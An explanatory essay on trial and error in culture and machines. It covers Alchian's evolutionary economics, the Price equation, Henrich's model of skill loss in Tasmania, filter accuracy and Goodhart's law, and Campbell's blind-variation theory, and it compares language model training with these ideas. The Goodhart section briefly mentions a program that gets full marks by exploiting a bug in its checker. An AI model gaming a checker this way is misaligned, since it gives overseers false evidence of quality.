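# Innovation as variation plus filtering: trial and error in human culture and in machines

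## The claim that new ideas are flawed copies that survived a test

Trial and error is one explanation of where new techniques, products and ideas come from. According to this explanation, people mostly imitate one another, and their copies contain mistakes and small changes, most of which are useless or harmful. Competition or contact with reality weeds out the harmful ones and leaves the few that help, which other people then copy. Nobody has to understand why the surviving version works. The explanation resembles Darwin's account of evolution, in which organisms inherit traits, mutations alter them and natural selection preserves the useful changes. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists have each developed a version of it. Computer scientists have turned it into evolutionary search, a family of programs that repeatedly alter stored candidates, score them and keep the best or most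 varied. The explanation is now also applied to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn by imitating human text.

One of the clearest early statements concerns business firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian attacked the textbook assumption that a firm picks whichever action will maximise its profit. He argued that a firm that cannot see the future cannot do this, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. One plan might have a higher average profit but risk a large loss, while another has a lower average and a narrower spread. A manager can prefer one of these plans, but it makes no sense to ask which is "the maximum".

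He had met this difficulty in practice. In *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), the historian of economics Clément Levallois traces the argument to his work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute financed by the US Air Force. He tested the formulas that aircraft makers used to forecast labour costs there in the late 1940s. For a run of 1,000 aircraft, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 25 per cent. If engineers with good records could do no better than that, managers choosing between two similar plans were mostly guessing.

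Alchian looked at the whole population of firms. Firms that take in more than they spend stay open, and firms that lose money close, whatever reasoning led to the result. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows where the stations are can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. An onlooker might credit the remaining drivers with foresight, although they were only lucky. If the petrol supply moves to a different road, some of the stranded drivers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

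His example about wages is less famous and closer to real life. Suppose wages rise, and every employer in a survey truthfully denies having adjusted the workforce. Firms that already happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour.

The survivors in these examples are better than their actual competitors, but they may still not be good. As Alchian put it, a race has a winner even if all the runners loaf. And if no traveller had happened to take the road with the petrol stations, nobody would have got through.

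Real managers do not choose at random, so Alchian added deliberate choice to his model. He argued that managers mostly copy. They look for what successful firms have in common and do the same, which is how an industry comes to have a customary markup, standard accounting ratios and a "proper" advertising policy. Copying also protects managers, since a deliberate departure from custom is hard to excuse if it goes wrong. But imperfect copying can produce new ideas. Alchian wrote that "even innovation is accounted for by imitation," because a firm trying to imitate a rival may get something wrong and prosper partly because of the mistake, which other firms then copy.

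He did not think that all innovation happens this way. He wrote that some people certainly innovate on purpose, either in hope of a great success or to escape a failure they see coming. But under uncertainty, he argued, their good intentions do not determine the result. People who break the rules "become" innovators afterwards if they succeed and "become" reckless if they fail. He also used a coin-tossing game to show that even a century-old firm may owe its age to luck. The claim that new ideas in general are flawed copies is therefore stronger than anything in his paper. He showed that flawed copying is enough to produce innovation when something tests the copies, but he gave no figures on how often innovation happens that way rather than by design.

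Near the end of the paper, Alchian compared his theory to Darwin's, matching imitation to genetic heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. When the economist Edith Penrose objected to biological analogies in social science, he replied in 1953 that his theory stood without the analogy, which he had added because readers of an earlier draft found it helpful. Levallois argues that the logic of the paper owes more to the physics of gases. The pressure of a gas is steady even though no one can predict the path of a single molecule, because the random movements average out. Similarly, an industry can behave predictably even when its individual firms are erratic.

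This reading protects the theory from the complaint that firms are not animals, but not from a narrower one, which Levallois records from Penrose and from the later economists Sidney Winter and Geoffrey Hodgson. They object that Alchian never specified what a firm has in place of genes. Unless something makes a profitable firm keep behaving as it did when it earned the profit, the firm survives but the useful behaviour is lost.

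### Variation, filter and retention

Penrose's complaint concerns only one part of a process made up of variation, selection and retention. Variation is the production of candidates that differ from what already exists. It can come from copying error, from combining existing things or from deliberate change. A copying error is any difference between an original and an imitation of it, intended or not. The filter is whatever determines which candidates people keep, such as a market, an experiment or a taste test, and selection is the action of the filter. Selective pressure is how strongly a candidate's survival depends on its quality. Retention is storing the kept candidates and passing them on, so that the next round starts from them. In Alchian's theory, imitation is how an industry retains a successful practice and, because firms imitate badly, it is also a source of variation.

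Suppose a lentil soup recipe passes from cook to cook. One cook misreads a teaspoon of cumin as a tablespoon. Another has run out of onions and uses leeks. Diners finish some versions and leave others half eaten, and cooks ask for the recipes for the versions that diners finish. After some years the soup is better, although no cook set out to improve it.

If every cook copied a soup recipe exactly, diners would have only one soup to choose from, so their preferences couldn't change the recipe. It would stay the same even if the shops began to sell a different kind of lentil that needed less water. If cooks varied the recipe but kept every change however it tasted, the soup would change over time, probably for the worse, since there are more ways to spoil a decent soup than to improve it. And if nobody wrote down or remembered the changes, a cook might make a superb pot by accident one day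 and go back to the old instructions the next, so the town would occasionally eat well but its recipe would never improve.

Selective pressure varies in strength. Children in a school canteen that serves one soup will eat most versions of it, but on a street with ten soup stalls, one bad batch can send the whole queue next door. Diners on the street therefore have much more influence over which recipes survive, even if diners in both places have equally good palates.

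How good the soup gets also depends on which changes cooks try. Alchian separated the chance that somebody tries a behaviour from the chance that it survives once tried. He thought the two were probably connected but doubted that a good option is likely to be tried just because it is good. A cook who knows that acid brightens lentils will reach for a lemon sooner than for chocolate, so knowledge must make some difference. The central dispute over the psychologist Donald Campbell's later theory that new ideas come from blind variation is about how much.

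### What makes feedback costly

In the Chicago example, a traveller who picks the wrong road suffers the consequences. Such feedback can be "costly" in three different senses, and each affects trial and error differently, so it is too simple to say that the process works because its feedback is costly.

A test can take a lot of money or time. Crash-testing a new car destroys the car, and a clinical trial of a drug can take years. This limits how many candidates people can test, so careless guessing is wasteful. A test's result is not more accurate simply because the test took more money or time.

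An error can also harm whoever made it, as when the traveller is stranded or the unprofitable firm closes. Alchian thought that in a changing environment, where a firm cannot compare one attempt with the next, "trial and error becomes survival or death." Such harm removes a bad practice along with the people who follow it, and it gives everyone else a reason to think before acting. It can also suppress variation. The manager Alchian describes copies other firms partly because a failed experiment would be inexcusable.

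Finally, the verdict can come from something other than the generator (the person or machine that produced the candidate). An outside verdict can catch errors that the generator would miss when judging its own work. For example, a cook whose sense of taste has faded will approve an oversalted soup, however carefully he samples it, because he can't taste the excess salt, but a diner will notice it.

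These three properties often occur together, as when a firm stakes its savings on a new product, but they don't have to. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Alpöge works for the AI company Anthropic and made the proof with its language model, Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the process as months of expert-guided work. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. One day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

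The verdict was independent of the generator in a strong sense, because several separately written programs checked the proof, and two of them have been mathematically proven never to accept a false one. One checker accepted the entire proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. An error would have caused Alpöge some embarrassment, but he and Claude could have gone back to work on the faulty step. The test was an excellent filter even though it was quick and failing it would have done little harm.

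One way Anthropic trains Claude relies on a constitution, a long statement of the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic reports that Claude itself uses this document to rank possible responses, and that the rankings can help train later versions. This filter takes few resources and does no harm, but the same kind of system writes the responses and ranks them. People wrote the constitution, so the test is not wholly internal. Still, if Claude misreads a passage when it writes a response, it may well misread the same passage when it ranks one.

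### Why a language model counts as an imitator

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into predictions about what comes next. Developers first gather text from across the internet and then show the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with what the human author wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to make the author's choice more likely next time. This stage, called pre-training, produces a skilled mimic of human writing. In post-training, developers may train the model further on selected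 examples of the work they want from it. They may also use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward and less likely when they earn a penalty. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences between answers. For tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check can decide the reward.

A program generates text from the finished model by feeding it a prompt, drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities (often after discarding the least likely tokens), adding that token to the text and repeating the procedure. A person who enters the same question twice will therefore often get two different answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this inconsistency among the weaknesses of current systems, and it is a weakness for users who want a dependable answer, but it also supplies trial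 and error with variants that take almost no effort to produce. The variants need not repeat anything in the training data. For example, the report describes a model that has trained on enough English Romantic poetry to produce new material in a similar style.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, regards imitation as a fatal limitation of language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models are about "mimicking people," whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and learns from that. He objected that the filter is missing, because when a model replies to somebody in a conversation, nothing afterwards shows it what the right reply would have been. Patel answered that pre-training already contains a kind of trial, since the model makes a guess and its weights change when the guess is wrong, much as a child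 tries to say a word and gets it wrong. He also pointed out that models rewarded for solving mathematical problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, where the task is to find a proof, but he thought the physical world was different because a learner there has to discover the consequences of its actions.

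Patel's comparison with the child is weaker than his point about mathematics. Pre-training corrects the model's guesses towards whatever the human author wrote, so a brilliant departure from the text counts as an error just as a silly one does. Only training by reward can favour a departure because it is better, and only where developers can score the result.

Beginning by imitating does not disqualify a model, since people begin that way too. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no individual could reason out how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and then prepare the meat safely. Each generation copies its elders, perhaps with a few adjustments, and the knowledge builds up. Sutton agreed, though he called such learning a small thing on top of basic trial and error. Arctic hunters' adjustments are also tested, because a bad one leaves them hungry or ill, and their children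 learn the version that fed the family.

Unlike the hunters, language models ordinarily do not retain a good variant, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. A clever idea from one conversation is lost to the next unless somebody saves it, software stores it in a memory the model can consult, or developers use it in later training. Trial and error needs variation, a filter and retention. Which of these do machines have, and for what kinds of problem?

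## What the mathematics of copying errors and selection shows

Suppose a burglar faces a lock with 20 dials, each with 10 settings, which gives 10^20 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all 20 dials are right, the burglar can only try one combination after another, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Now suppose the lock is worn, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar turns one dial until it clicks, leaves it there and moves on to the next. Each dial takes at most 10 tries, so the whole lock takes at most 200.

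The burglar guesses no better with the worn lock, but the click filters the guesses one dial at a time, and leaving a correct dial alone is retention. If the burglar forgot each click and scrambled all 20 dials after every try, each try would again have a 1 in 10^20 chance of opening the lock.

Most real problems lie between the two locks, because a change often helps only in combination with others. If the dials clicked in pairs, and only when both were right, the burglar would need at most 1,000 tries, 100 for each of the ten pairs. If they clicked in groups of five, the burglar would need up to 400,000. Retention therefore saves more work when the filter can detect smaller steps.

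### The Price equation

A dial stays where the burglar leaves it. A skill that passes from person to person does not, because the copy is usually worse than the original. Learning from the best people pulls the average skill up while bad copying drags it down. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two effects:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E(fΔz)

Here z is a person's skill, and Δz̄ is the change in average skill from one generation of learners to the next. The attention a person gets, f, is the number of learners who copy that person divided by the average number of learners per person. Cov(f, z), the covariance of attention and skill, measures selection and is positive when learners tend to choose skilled people. Δz is the gap between a person's skill and the skill of those who copied that person. E(fΔz) is the average gap weighted by attention, and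 it measures the effect of imperfect transmission.

For example, four cooks have skills of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which average 5. Of four apprentices, two copy the best cook, one copies the cook with a skill of 6, and one copies the cook with a skill of 4. Counting the best cook twice, the chosen teachers average 6.5, so selection contributes +1.5. If each apprentice ends up one point worse than their teacher, transmission contributes −1, and the apprentices average 5.5. The average rises even though every apprentice is worse than their teacher. If each apprentice lost two points, the average would drop to 4.5.

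The selection term is zero if learners choose teachers without regard to skill, or if all the teachers are equally skilled. The equation holds for anything that gets copied, including genes, speech sounds and recipes, and no observation could contradict it. It becomes a theory only when someone adds a claim about who copies whom and how accurately.

### A skill that is hard to copy

Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist whom Patel cited on seal hunting, made both claims in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He wanted to explain how a population could lose a useful skill even though everyone in it was trying to learn from the best. In his model, N learners all copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, so the selection term is the gap between that person's skill and the average.

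Henrich assumed that each learner's result comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward higher skill. The curve peaks a distance α below the teacher's skill, so α is how far the typical copy falls short. The curve's spread, β, is large when learners make very different mistakes. Both numbers are small for an easy skill. If a skill is hard but everybody gets it wrong in the same way, α is large and β is small.

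The average of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its mode because of the long right tail (0.577 is Euler's constant). The average copy is therefore worse than the original by α − 0.577β, so the transmission term is −α + 0.577β.

To find the selection term, Henrich needed to know how far the best of N people stands above the average. The chance that all N results fall below some level is the chance for a single result multiplied by itself N times. With most distributions this produces a curve of a new shape. With a Gumbel distribution it produces the same curve, moved to the right by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The previous generation learned in the same way, so its skills also have spread β, and its best member stands β ln N above its average. Adding the two terms gives the change in average skill per generation:

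Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

For a skill with α = 6 and β = 1, copying errors lower average skill by 5.423 points per generation, whatever the population size. With 100 learners, selection raises it by 4.605 points, so average skill falls by 0.818 each generation. With 1,000 learners, selection raises it by 6.908 points, so average skill rises by 1.485. Average skill stays constant at about 227 learners.

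Group size matters because only about one learner in 400 ends up better than the teacher. The chance that at least one does is 22 per cent in a class of 100 and 92 per cent in a class of 1,000. The next generation copies only the best learner, so the others' failures are not passed on.

Variation helps in this model even though it comes from mistakes, because if all learners misunderstand the teacher in the same way, there are no differences to select from. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the break-even population from 227 to 12.

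The break-even population is e^(α/β − 0.577), so it grows very quickly as a skill becomes harder to copy. With β = 1, it is 616 for α = 7 and 4,550 for α = 9. A simulation in the "Demography" chapter of an online textbook on cultural evolution gave thresholds of about 639 and 4,806. These are higher mostly because all learners in the simulation start with identical skill, so the first round has no best person to copy.

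A fall in population can therefore make some skills decline while others keep improving. If N drops from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with α = 6 still improves, though more slowly, while a skill with α = 8 starts to decline. Henrich proposed this as an explanation for why Tasmania apparently lost complex tools but not simple ones after rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland.

### The dispute over Henrich's assumptions

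The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), rejected both the explanation and the model behind it. He objected, among other things, that nobody can find and learn from the most skilled person in a population of thousands. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, agreed that this assumption was unrealistic but said that making it worked against his own conclusion. If learners can see only the best person in their own band, they choose from a smaller pool, and the skill declines sooner.

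That answer works well for explaining why skills disappear. But in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, the philosopher Krist Vaesen (2012) pointed out that assuming learners choose their teachers perfectly is a weakness when explaining why skills improve, because the assumption then favours the conclusion. He tested a simulation by other researchers that used Henrich's copying rule to explain a burst of new technology in the Stone Age. When learners picked teachers at random or preferred typical ones, population size made almost no difference. Even when they strongly preferred skilled teachers, the skills a population of 1,000 could maintain were only slightly more complex than those a population of 250 could.

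Henrich also considered learners who copy their parents. He calculated that if a proportion p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, the whole formula is multiplied by p, so change is slower but the break-even population stays the same. This holds only if children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as everyone else does, and half the learners copy a parent, the result is different. With α = 6, β = 1 and 1,000 learners, selection then adds only 3.454 points against a loss of 5.423, so the skill declines, whereas Henrich's formula gives an improvement of 0.742. The correction makes decline more likely, which fits his argument about Tasmania, but it means that the break-even population depends on how people choose their teachers.

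Read's other main complaint was that Henrich had plotted his results for values of α/β above 4, which Read thought unrealistic. Henrich replied with an example in which a grandmaster who scores 150 in an archery test trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. He gave α as 120 and β as 20, a ratio of 6, and asked whether this seemed implausible. These values don't quite match his description, because with β = 20 only about 35 per cent of the archers would score between 20 and 40. But it is easy to believe that a master would be far better than nearly all of the pupils.

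Read and his colleague Claes Andersson think that such masters are less rare than the model requires. They observe in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* (2020) that a group of 500 people should contain about 10 whose skill is in the top 2 per cent, so even a small society has several experts. This does not answer Henrich directly, because some people are always in the top 2 per cent, however unskilled the group is, and his model depends on whether any learner equals the teacher.

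Their objection can still be put in Henrich's terms. If one learner in 50 can match the teacher, α/β is about 3.9 and the break-even population is 28, about the size of a band of hunter-gatherers. If only one in 400 can, α/β is about 6 and the break-even population is 227. The two sides therefore disagree about a quantity that researchers could measure by teaching people to make fishing nets or bone tools and comparing their work with the teacher's. In 2004, Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate it.

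The choice of the Gumbel distribution matters less. Henrich justified it by noting that the highest values in repeated samples from many distributions follow a Gumbel curve. Vaesen replied that the particular Gumbel curve depends on the original distribution, so he reworked the model with a normal distribution (a bell curve). Population size still had an effect, but a weaker one. With β = 1, going from 100 learners to 1,000 adds 2.30 points per generation in Henrich's version but only 0.94 with normally distributed skills of the same variance. Population must therefore fall further to cause the same loss of skill.

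A more serious limitation is that the formula covers a single round of learning. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that Henrich held α fixed, although a skill might become easier to copy as it gets cruder. In Henrich's archery example, the class shrinks from 1,000 novices to 10. By his formula, the best of 1,000 would score about 180, better than the old grandmaster, and the best of 10 would score about 88. If that archer then taught the next class and α stayed at 120, a typical pupil would score −32. But pupils cannot lose 120 points from a teacher who has only 88. The decline would slow and perhaps stop at some simpler level of archery, roughly as Henrich expected, but the formula does not show this.

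Andersson and Read also note that a fall in population has no effect unless a society's skills are close to the limit of what it can maintain. If every skill needs only 20 learners, a drop from 20,000 people to 5,000 changes nothing. They think hunter-gatherers were in this position, since each small band had to do everything it needed for itself.

Read's own explanation for lost skills is that practice takes time, so people stop practising a skill when it is no longer worth the effort. Henrich asked how people would know that it wasn't worth it. On an island where nobody throws boomerangs, a young hunter cannot tell how long it would take to learn. Even if a few people did throw them, the hunter would see the dead wallabies but not the hours of practice. If the hunter learns from other people how much practice it takes, the explanation again depends on copying. If successful hunters are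 the ones who don't waste time on boomerangs, others can avoid the mistake by imitating them without working out why.

Henrich described his aim as showing the logic of an argument and deriving qualitative predictions that are not obvious. His model shows that a population can lose a valuable skill even though its members are no less intelligent than before, all of them try to copy the most skilled person, and the environment has not changed. But a model like this can show only that a process is sufficient to produce a pattern, and other processes can produce the same pattern. People may stop making a tool because they no longer need it, or a small group may lose a tool by chance, as when eight of its ten adults make barbed spears but most of the children happen to learn from the other two. To show that the model's process caused a real loss, one would need evidence about how people chose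 their teachers, how badly they copied them and how many of them were in contact.

### When the filter is inaccurate

Henrich's model assumes that learners can see who is most skilled, but real learners usually see results, which depend partly on luck. In an appendix, Henrich considers young hunters who copy whoever brought back the most meat, and works out how this affects one underlying skill, such as knowledge of prey. The selection term is then the product of three numbers: how much the knowledge adds to the catch, how strongly a big catch attracts imitators, and how much hunters differ in their knowledge. If any of these is zero, copying successful hunters does not improve knowledge of prey.

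The same reasoning applies to any filter that scores candidates imperfectly, whether they are hunters, recipes or designs. Filter accuracy is the correlation between the score that a candidate gets and its true quality, written ρ. Suppose that both quality and score follow normal distributions (more exactly, that they are jointly normal), and measure each in standard deviations from its average. A candidate's expected quality is then ρ times its score, because the rest of its quality is unrelated to the score and averages zero. If somebody generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected quality of the winner is

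ρ × (the expected highest value among n draws from a normal distribution).

| Candidates | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 1.46 |

Ten candidates and a perfect filter give a better result on average than a million candidates and a filter with an accuracy (ρ) of 0.3. The weak filter would need about four million candidates to match that, because the expected highest value grows more and more slowly as candidates are added, while the result is directly proportional to ρ. When the weak filter selects one of 1,000 candidates, its choice is worse than the average candidate about 16 per cent of the time.

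Testing fewer candidates more carefully can therefore be better. Suppose somebody can run 1,000 tests, each with an accuracy of 0.3. Testing 1,000 candidates once gives an expected quality of 0.97. Testing 100 candidates ten times each and averaging the scores raises the accuracy to about 0.7 and the expected quality to 1.77. This works only if the errors in the ten tests are independent, so the cook who cannot taste excess salt gains nothing by trying the soup ten times.

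Retention makes a larger difference. Instead of testing 1,000 candidates at once, somebody could test 100, keep the winner, test 100 variations on it, and so on for ten rounds in total. If each round offers as much room for improvement as the last, and the copies are faithful, even a poor filter with an accuracy of 0.3 yields a total gain of 7.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 for a single round of 1,000 tests.

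When copies are worse than their originals, however, a poor filter can cause average skill to fall. Suppose that 1,000 learners all copy the person who appears to be the best, and that the average copy is two standard deviations worse than the original. With a perfect filter, they gain 3.24 standard deviations from selection and lose 2 from copying errors, so average skill rises. With an accuracy of 0.6, they gain only 1.94, so average skill falls. The break-even accuracy is about 0.62.

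All of these figures assume normally distributed errors. With such errors, the winner's score is higher than its true quality on average, but adding candidates still improves the expected result. Adding candidates no longer reliably does so if the filter occasionally makes very large errors.

Suppose a filter scores every candidate perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a fault that adds 10 points to its score without affecting its quality. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.95. If the normal formula applied, the best of 1,000 candidates would have an expected quality of about 3.1. But there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,000 has the fault, and then a faulty candidate wins. The expected quality of the selected candidate is 1.52 with 10 candidates, 2.27 with 100 and 1.37 with 1,000. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 therefore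 lowers the expected quality of the winner while greatly raising its expected score.

In this example the bonus is always 10 points, so a very large search would eventually choose among the faulty candidates and begin to find good ones again. If the errors have no size limit, the search may never recover. Suppose that quality is normally distributed, and that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks in proportion to 1/x³. Such an error distribution is called heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. About one error in 1,000 is larger than 10, but fewer than one candidate in 10^23 has a quality above 10. Almost every candidate with an enormous score therefore has an enormous error, and could be of any quality. As the number of candidates increases, the winning score rises without limit, while the winner's expected quality eventually falls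 back towards that of a candidate picked at random.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the common saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mathematics shows a mild version and a severe one. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, selecting for high scores still improves quality, but by less than the scores indicate. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is normally distributed, selecting hard enough for high scores doesn't improve quality at all, as when a program gets full marks by exploiting a bug in the checker that scores it.

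The quality of ideas can have a heavy tail too. If a few ideas are thousands of times more valuable than the typical one and the filter's errors are only moderate, an extremely high score almost certainly belongs to an extremely good idea, so searching widely is worthwhile. If the tails of quality and error shrink at the same rate, a fixed fraction of the extreme scores come from high quality rather than error. Knowing the correlation between score and quality is not enough to tell these cases apart. That requires checking some of the highest-scoring candidates by another method.

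### Alchian's grasshopper

The ten rounds of testing described above assumed that there was always room for improvement nearby. Alchian doubted that this was true in business. He gave two conditions that trial and error must meet to reach the best available option. The person trying something must be able to classify the result as a success or a failure, which means comparing it with what other actions would have produced. There must also be a path to the best option on which each step improves the result.

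He illustrated the need for a rising path with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always crawling upwards, it can get to the top of its rock. To get to the top of the mound, it might have to go down for a while or hop to another rock, and it cannot see that this would be worthwhile. Mathematicians call the top of that rock a local optimum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall.

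The worn lock meets both of Alchian's conditions, because a click is easy to recognise and the burglar never has to undo one dial to get another right. A soup recipe may not meet them. Suppose a town has an excellent lentil soup that every small change makes worse. Its people might prefer a good fish soup, but diners will reject every step towards it, because lentil soup with a little fish is worse than either. Henrich's model has no such obstacles, because skill is a single number that can always go higher. Andersson and Read note that, taken literally, the formula implies that skill rises for ever once the population is large enough, although real skills, such as running a fast mile, get harder to improve.

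A large copying error might carry the grasshopper to another rock, but if it lands lower than where it started, a strict filter will reject the new position before it can climb. Weaker selection would let it stay. In a population, many grasshoppers can also start on different rocks, and some may already be on the right one. Alchian had a similar view of how success comes about in an economy. He wrote that the system finds it through "a blanketing shotgun process", not through any individual's converging search.

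Alchian thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against economic life meeting his two conditions, though he admitted he could not prove it. Even those conditions apply only when the environment stays the same. Suppose a firm raises its prices and its profits then rise. If nothing else has changed, the firm can conclude that the new prices are better. If a boom began in the same month, it knows only that the result was tolerable, not whether the old prices would have done better. A changing environment also moves the rocks, so a firm that has been climbing steadily may now be in a poor position, or the highest rock may be somewhere else.

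Imitating successful rivals does not solve this problem, because their profits reflect conditions that may have passed. In the filter formula, the correlation between a firm's past success and the present value of what it does falls when conditions change. In the example of 1,000 learners whose copies are two standard deviations worse than the original, copying the most successful becomes harmful once that correlation falls below 0.62.

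Differences among its members protect a population from change, as they did for the travellers leaving Chicago when the petrol supply moved to another road. Imitation reduces these differences. In Henrich's formula, if all learners make the same mistakes, β is zero and the average skill falls by α in every generation, no matter how many learners there are.

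## Whether ideas are generated blindly

In Henrich's model, no learner sets out to improve on the teacher. A few surpass the teacher through lucky mistakes, and the next generation copies them. Inventors, however, try things that they expect to work. If their expectations are usually right, their success comes mostly from what they already know, and the final test only confirms it. If their expectations are usually wrong, they are more like a burglar trying combinations on a 20-dial lock, and their success depends on how many tries they can make.

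The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that whenever people go beyond what they already know, they have to try things without knowing which will work. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from one kind of process, whether an animal is finding its way round an obstacle or a scientist is forming a theory. The process needs variation, consistent selection and retention. Selection must be consistent because a cook who prefers salty soup on Monday and bland soup on Tuesday will not improve the recipe.

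The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain described invention as trial and error in *The Senses and the Intellect* (1855), four years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He thought that the greatest practical inventions depend so much on chance that an inventor can only "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments." The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has written more in defence of Campbell's theory than anyone else, reports in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's advice while writing the *Origin* but never read it.

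### What Campbell meant by "blind"

A search is blind when the order of its trials has nothing to do with where the solution is. Somebody who looks for lost keys by opening every drawer in the house from left to right is searching blindly, even though the order is planned. Random trials are only one kind of blind trial. Simonton admits that he spread confusion in his earlier work by treating "blind" and "random" as equivalent.

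Campbell listed what "blind" suggested to him and gave no strict definition. Simonton's 2013 article *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* quotes two items on the list. The variations must be independent of the conditions in which they occur, and the trials must be "uncorrelated with the solution", so that a correct trial is no more likely at one point in the series than at another. Campbell also excluded trials that use the direction of the previous error to correct it. He thought that if a searcher does seem to home in on the answer, the searcher must be getting some partial feedback, and the blind search is going on at another level. With the worn lock, for example, the burglar gets steadily closer to opening it, but each turn of a dial is still a guess.

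In *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, the educational psychologist Gary Cziko, a supporter of Campbell, uses a puzzle from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler to explain how a person can know a good deal about a problem and still search blindly. A rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal that joins the other two corners. The answer is obvious once somebody imagines the other diagonal, which is a radius because it runs from the centre to the circumference. The two diagonals of a rectangle are equal, so the first is also as long as the radius.

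Köhler asked why anyone would think of drawing that line before knowing what it would show. Cziko answers that people who don't see the solution at once try one way of looking at the figure after another until one works. Knowing geometry limits the lines they consider, but they still don't know in advance which one will help.

### Thought as a substitute for costly trials

Campbell knew that people seldom behave like the burglar. He explained their foresight as the stored result of earlier trial and error. An animal that has found a cliff at the end of a path can reject that path next time without walking it. Its memory is what Campbell called a vicarious selector, an internal substitute for testing ideas against the world. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, describes retained knowledge as a selector that anticipates the environment's own selection.

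One of Campbell's examples was a ship's radar. A ship without a pilot could find its way into a harbour by sailing in all directions and hitting things. Radar replaces these collisions with a beam, which still sweeps round blindly and mostly returns nothing useful, but its misses don't damage the ship. Eyes do a similar job for animals, and thought does it for people, who can imagine an action and reject it without moving. Campbell saw these substitutes as a nested hierarchy, in which each level's trials take less effort and risk than those of the level below, but depend on that lower level for their accuracy. Natural selection kept vision accurate, for example, because animals that saw solid ground where there was a cliff left few descendants.

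The saving depends on how accurate the stand-in is. Suppose an engineer imagines 100 designs and builds only the one she judges best, with a filter accuracy of 0.6. By the filter formula, that design will on average be 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. She would have to build and perfectly test about nine random designs to do as well.

In this example the engineer imagines designs without knowing which are good, but she does not build them blindly. Much of the dispute over Campbell's theory is between people who accept this description but disagree about whether "blind" should refer to the imagining or the building.

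### Simonton's formula

Campbell never defined creativity, and Simonton argues that the quarrel would vanish if both sides defined their terms. He describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1, all of them from the creator's own point of view:

- p is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset, so 1 − p is its originality.
- u is its utility, meaning how useful it finally turns out to be.
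- v is how much the creator knew about that utility beforehand, so 1 − v is how surprising the result is.

Creativity, c, is the product of originality, utility and surprise:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931 illustrates what the formula is meant to describe. Two strings hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and volunteers had to tie them together using objects in the room. Most solutions were obvious, such as tying an extension cord to one string and carrying it across to the other. The clever solution was to tie a pair of pliers to one string as a weight, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

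Maier did not measure p, u or v, but plausible values show how the formula works. If the extension cord comes to mind easily (p = 0.8), works (u = 1), and looks almost certain to work (v = 0.9), its creativity is 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the pendulum seldom comes to mind (p = 0.1), works nearly as well (u = 0.9), and seems unlikely to work until somebody tries it (v = 0.2), its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

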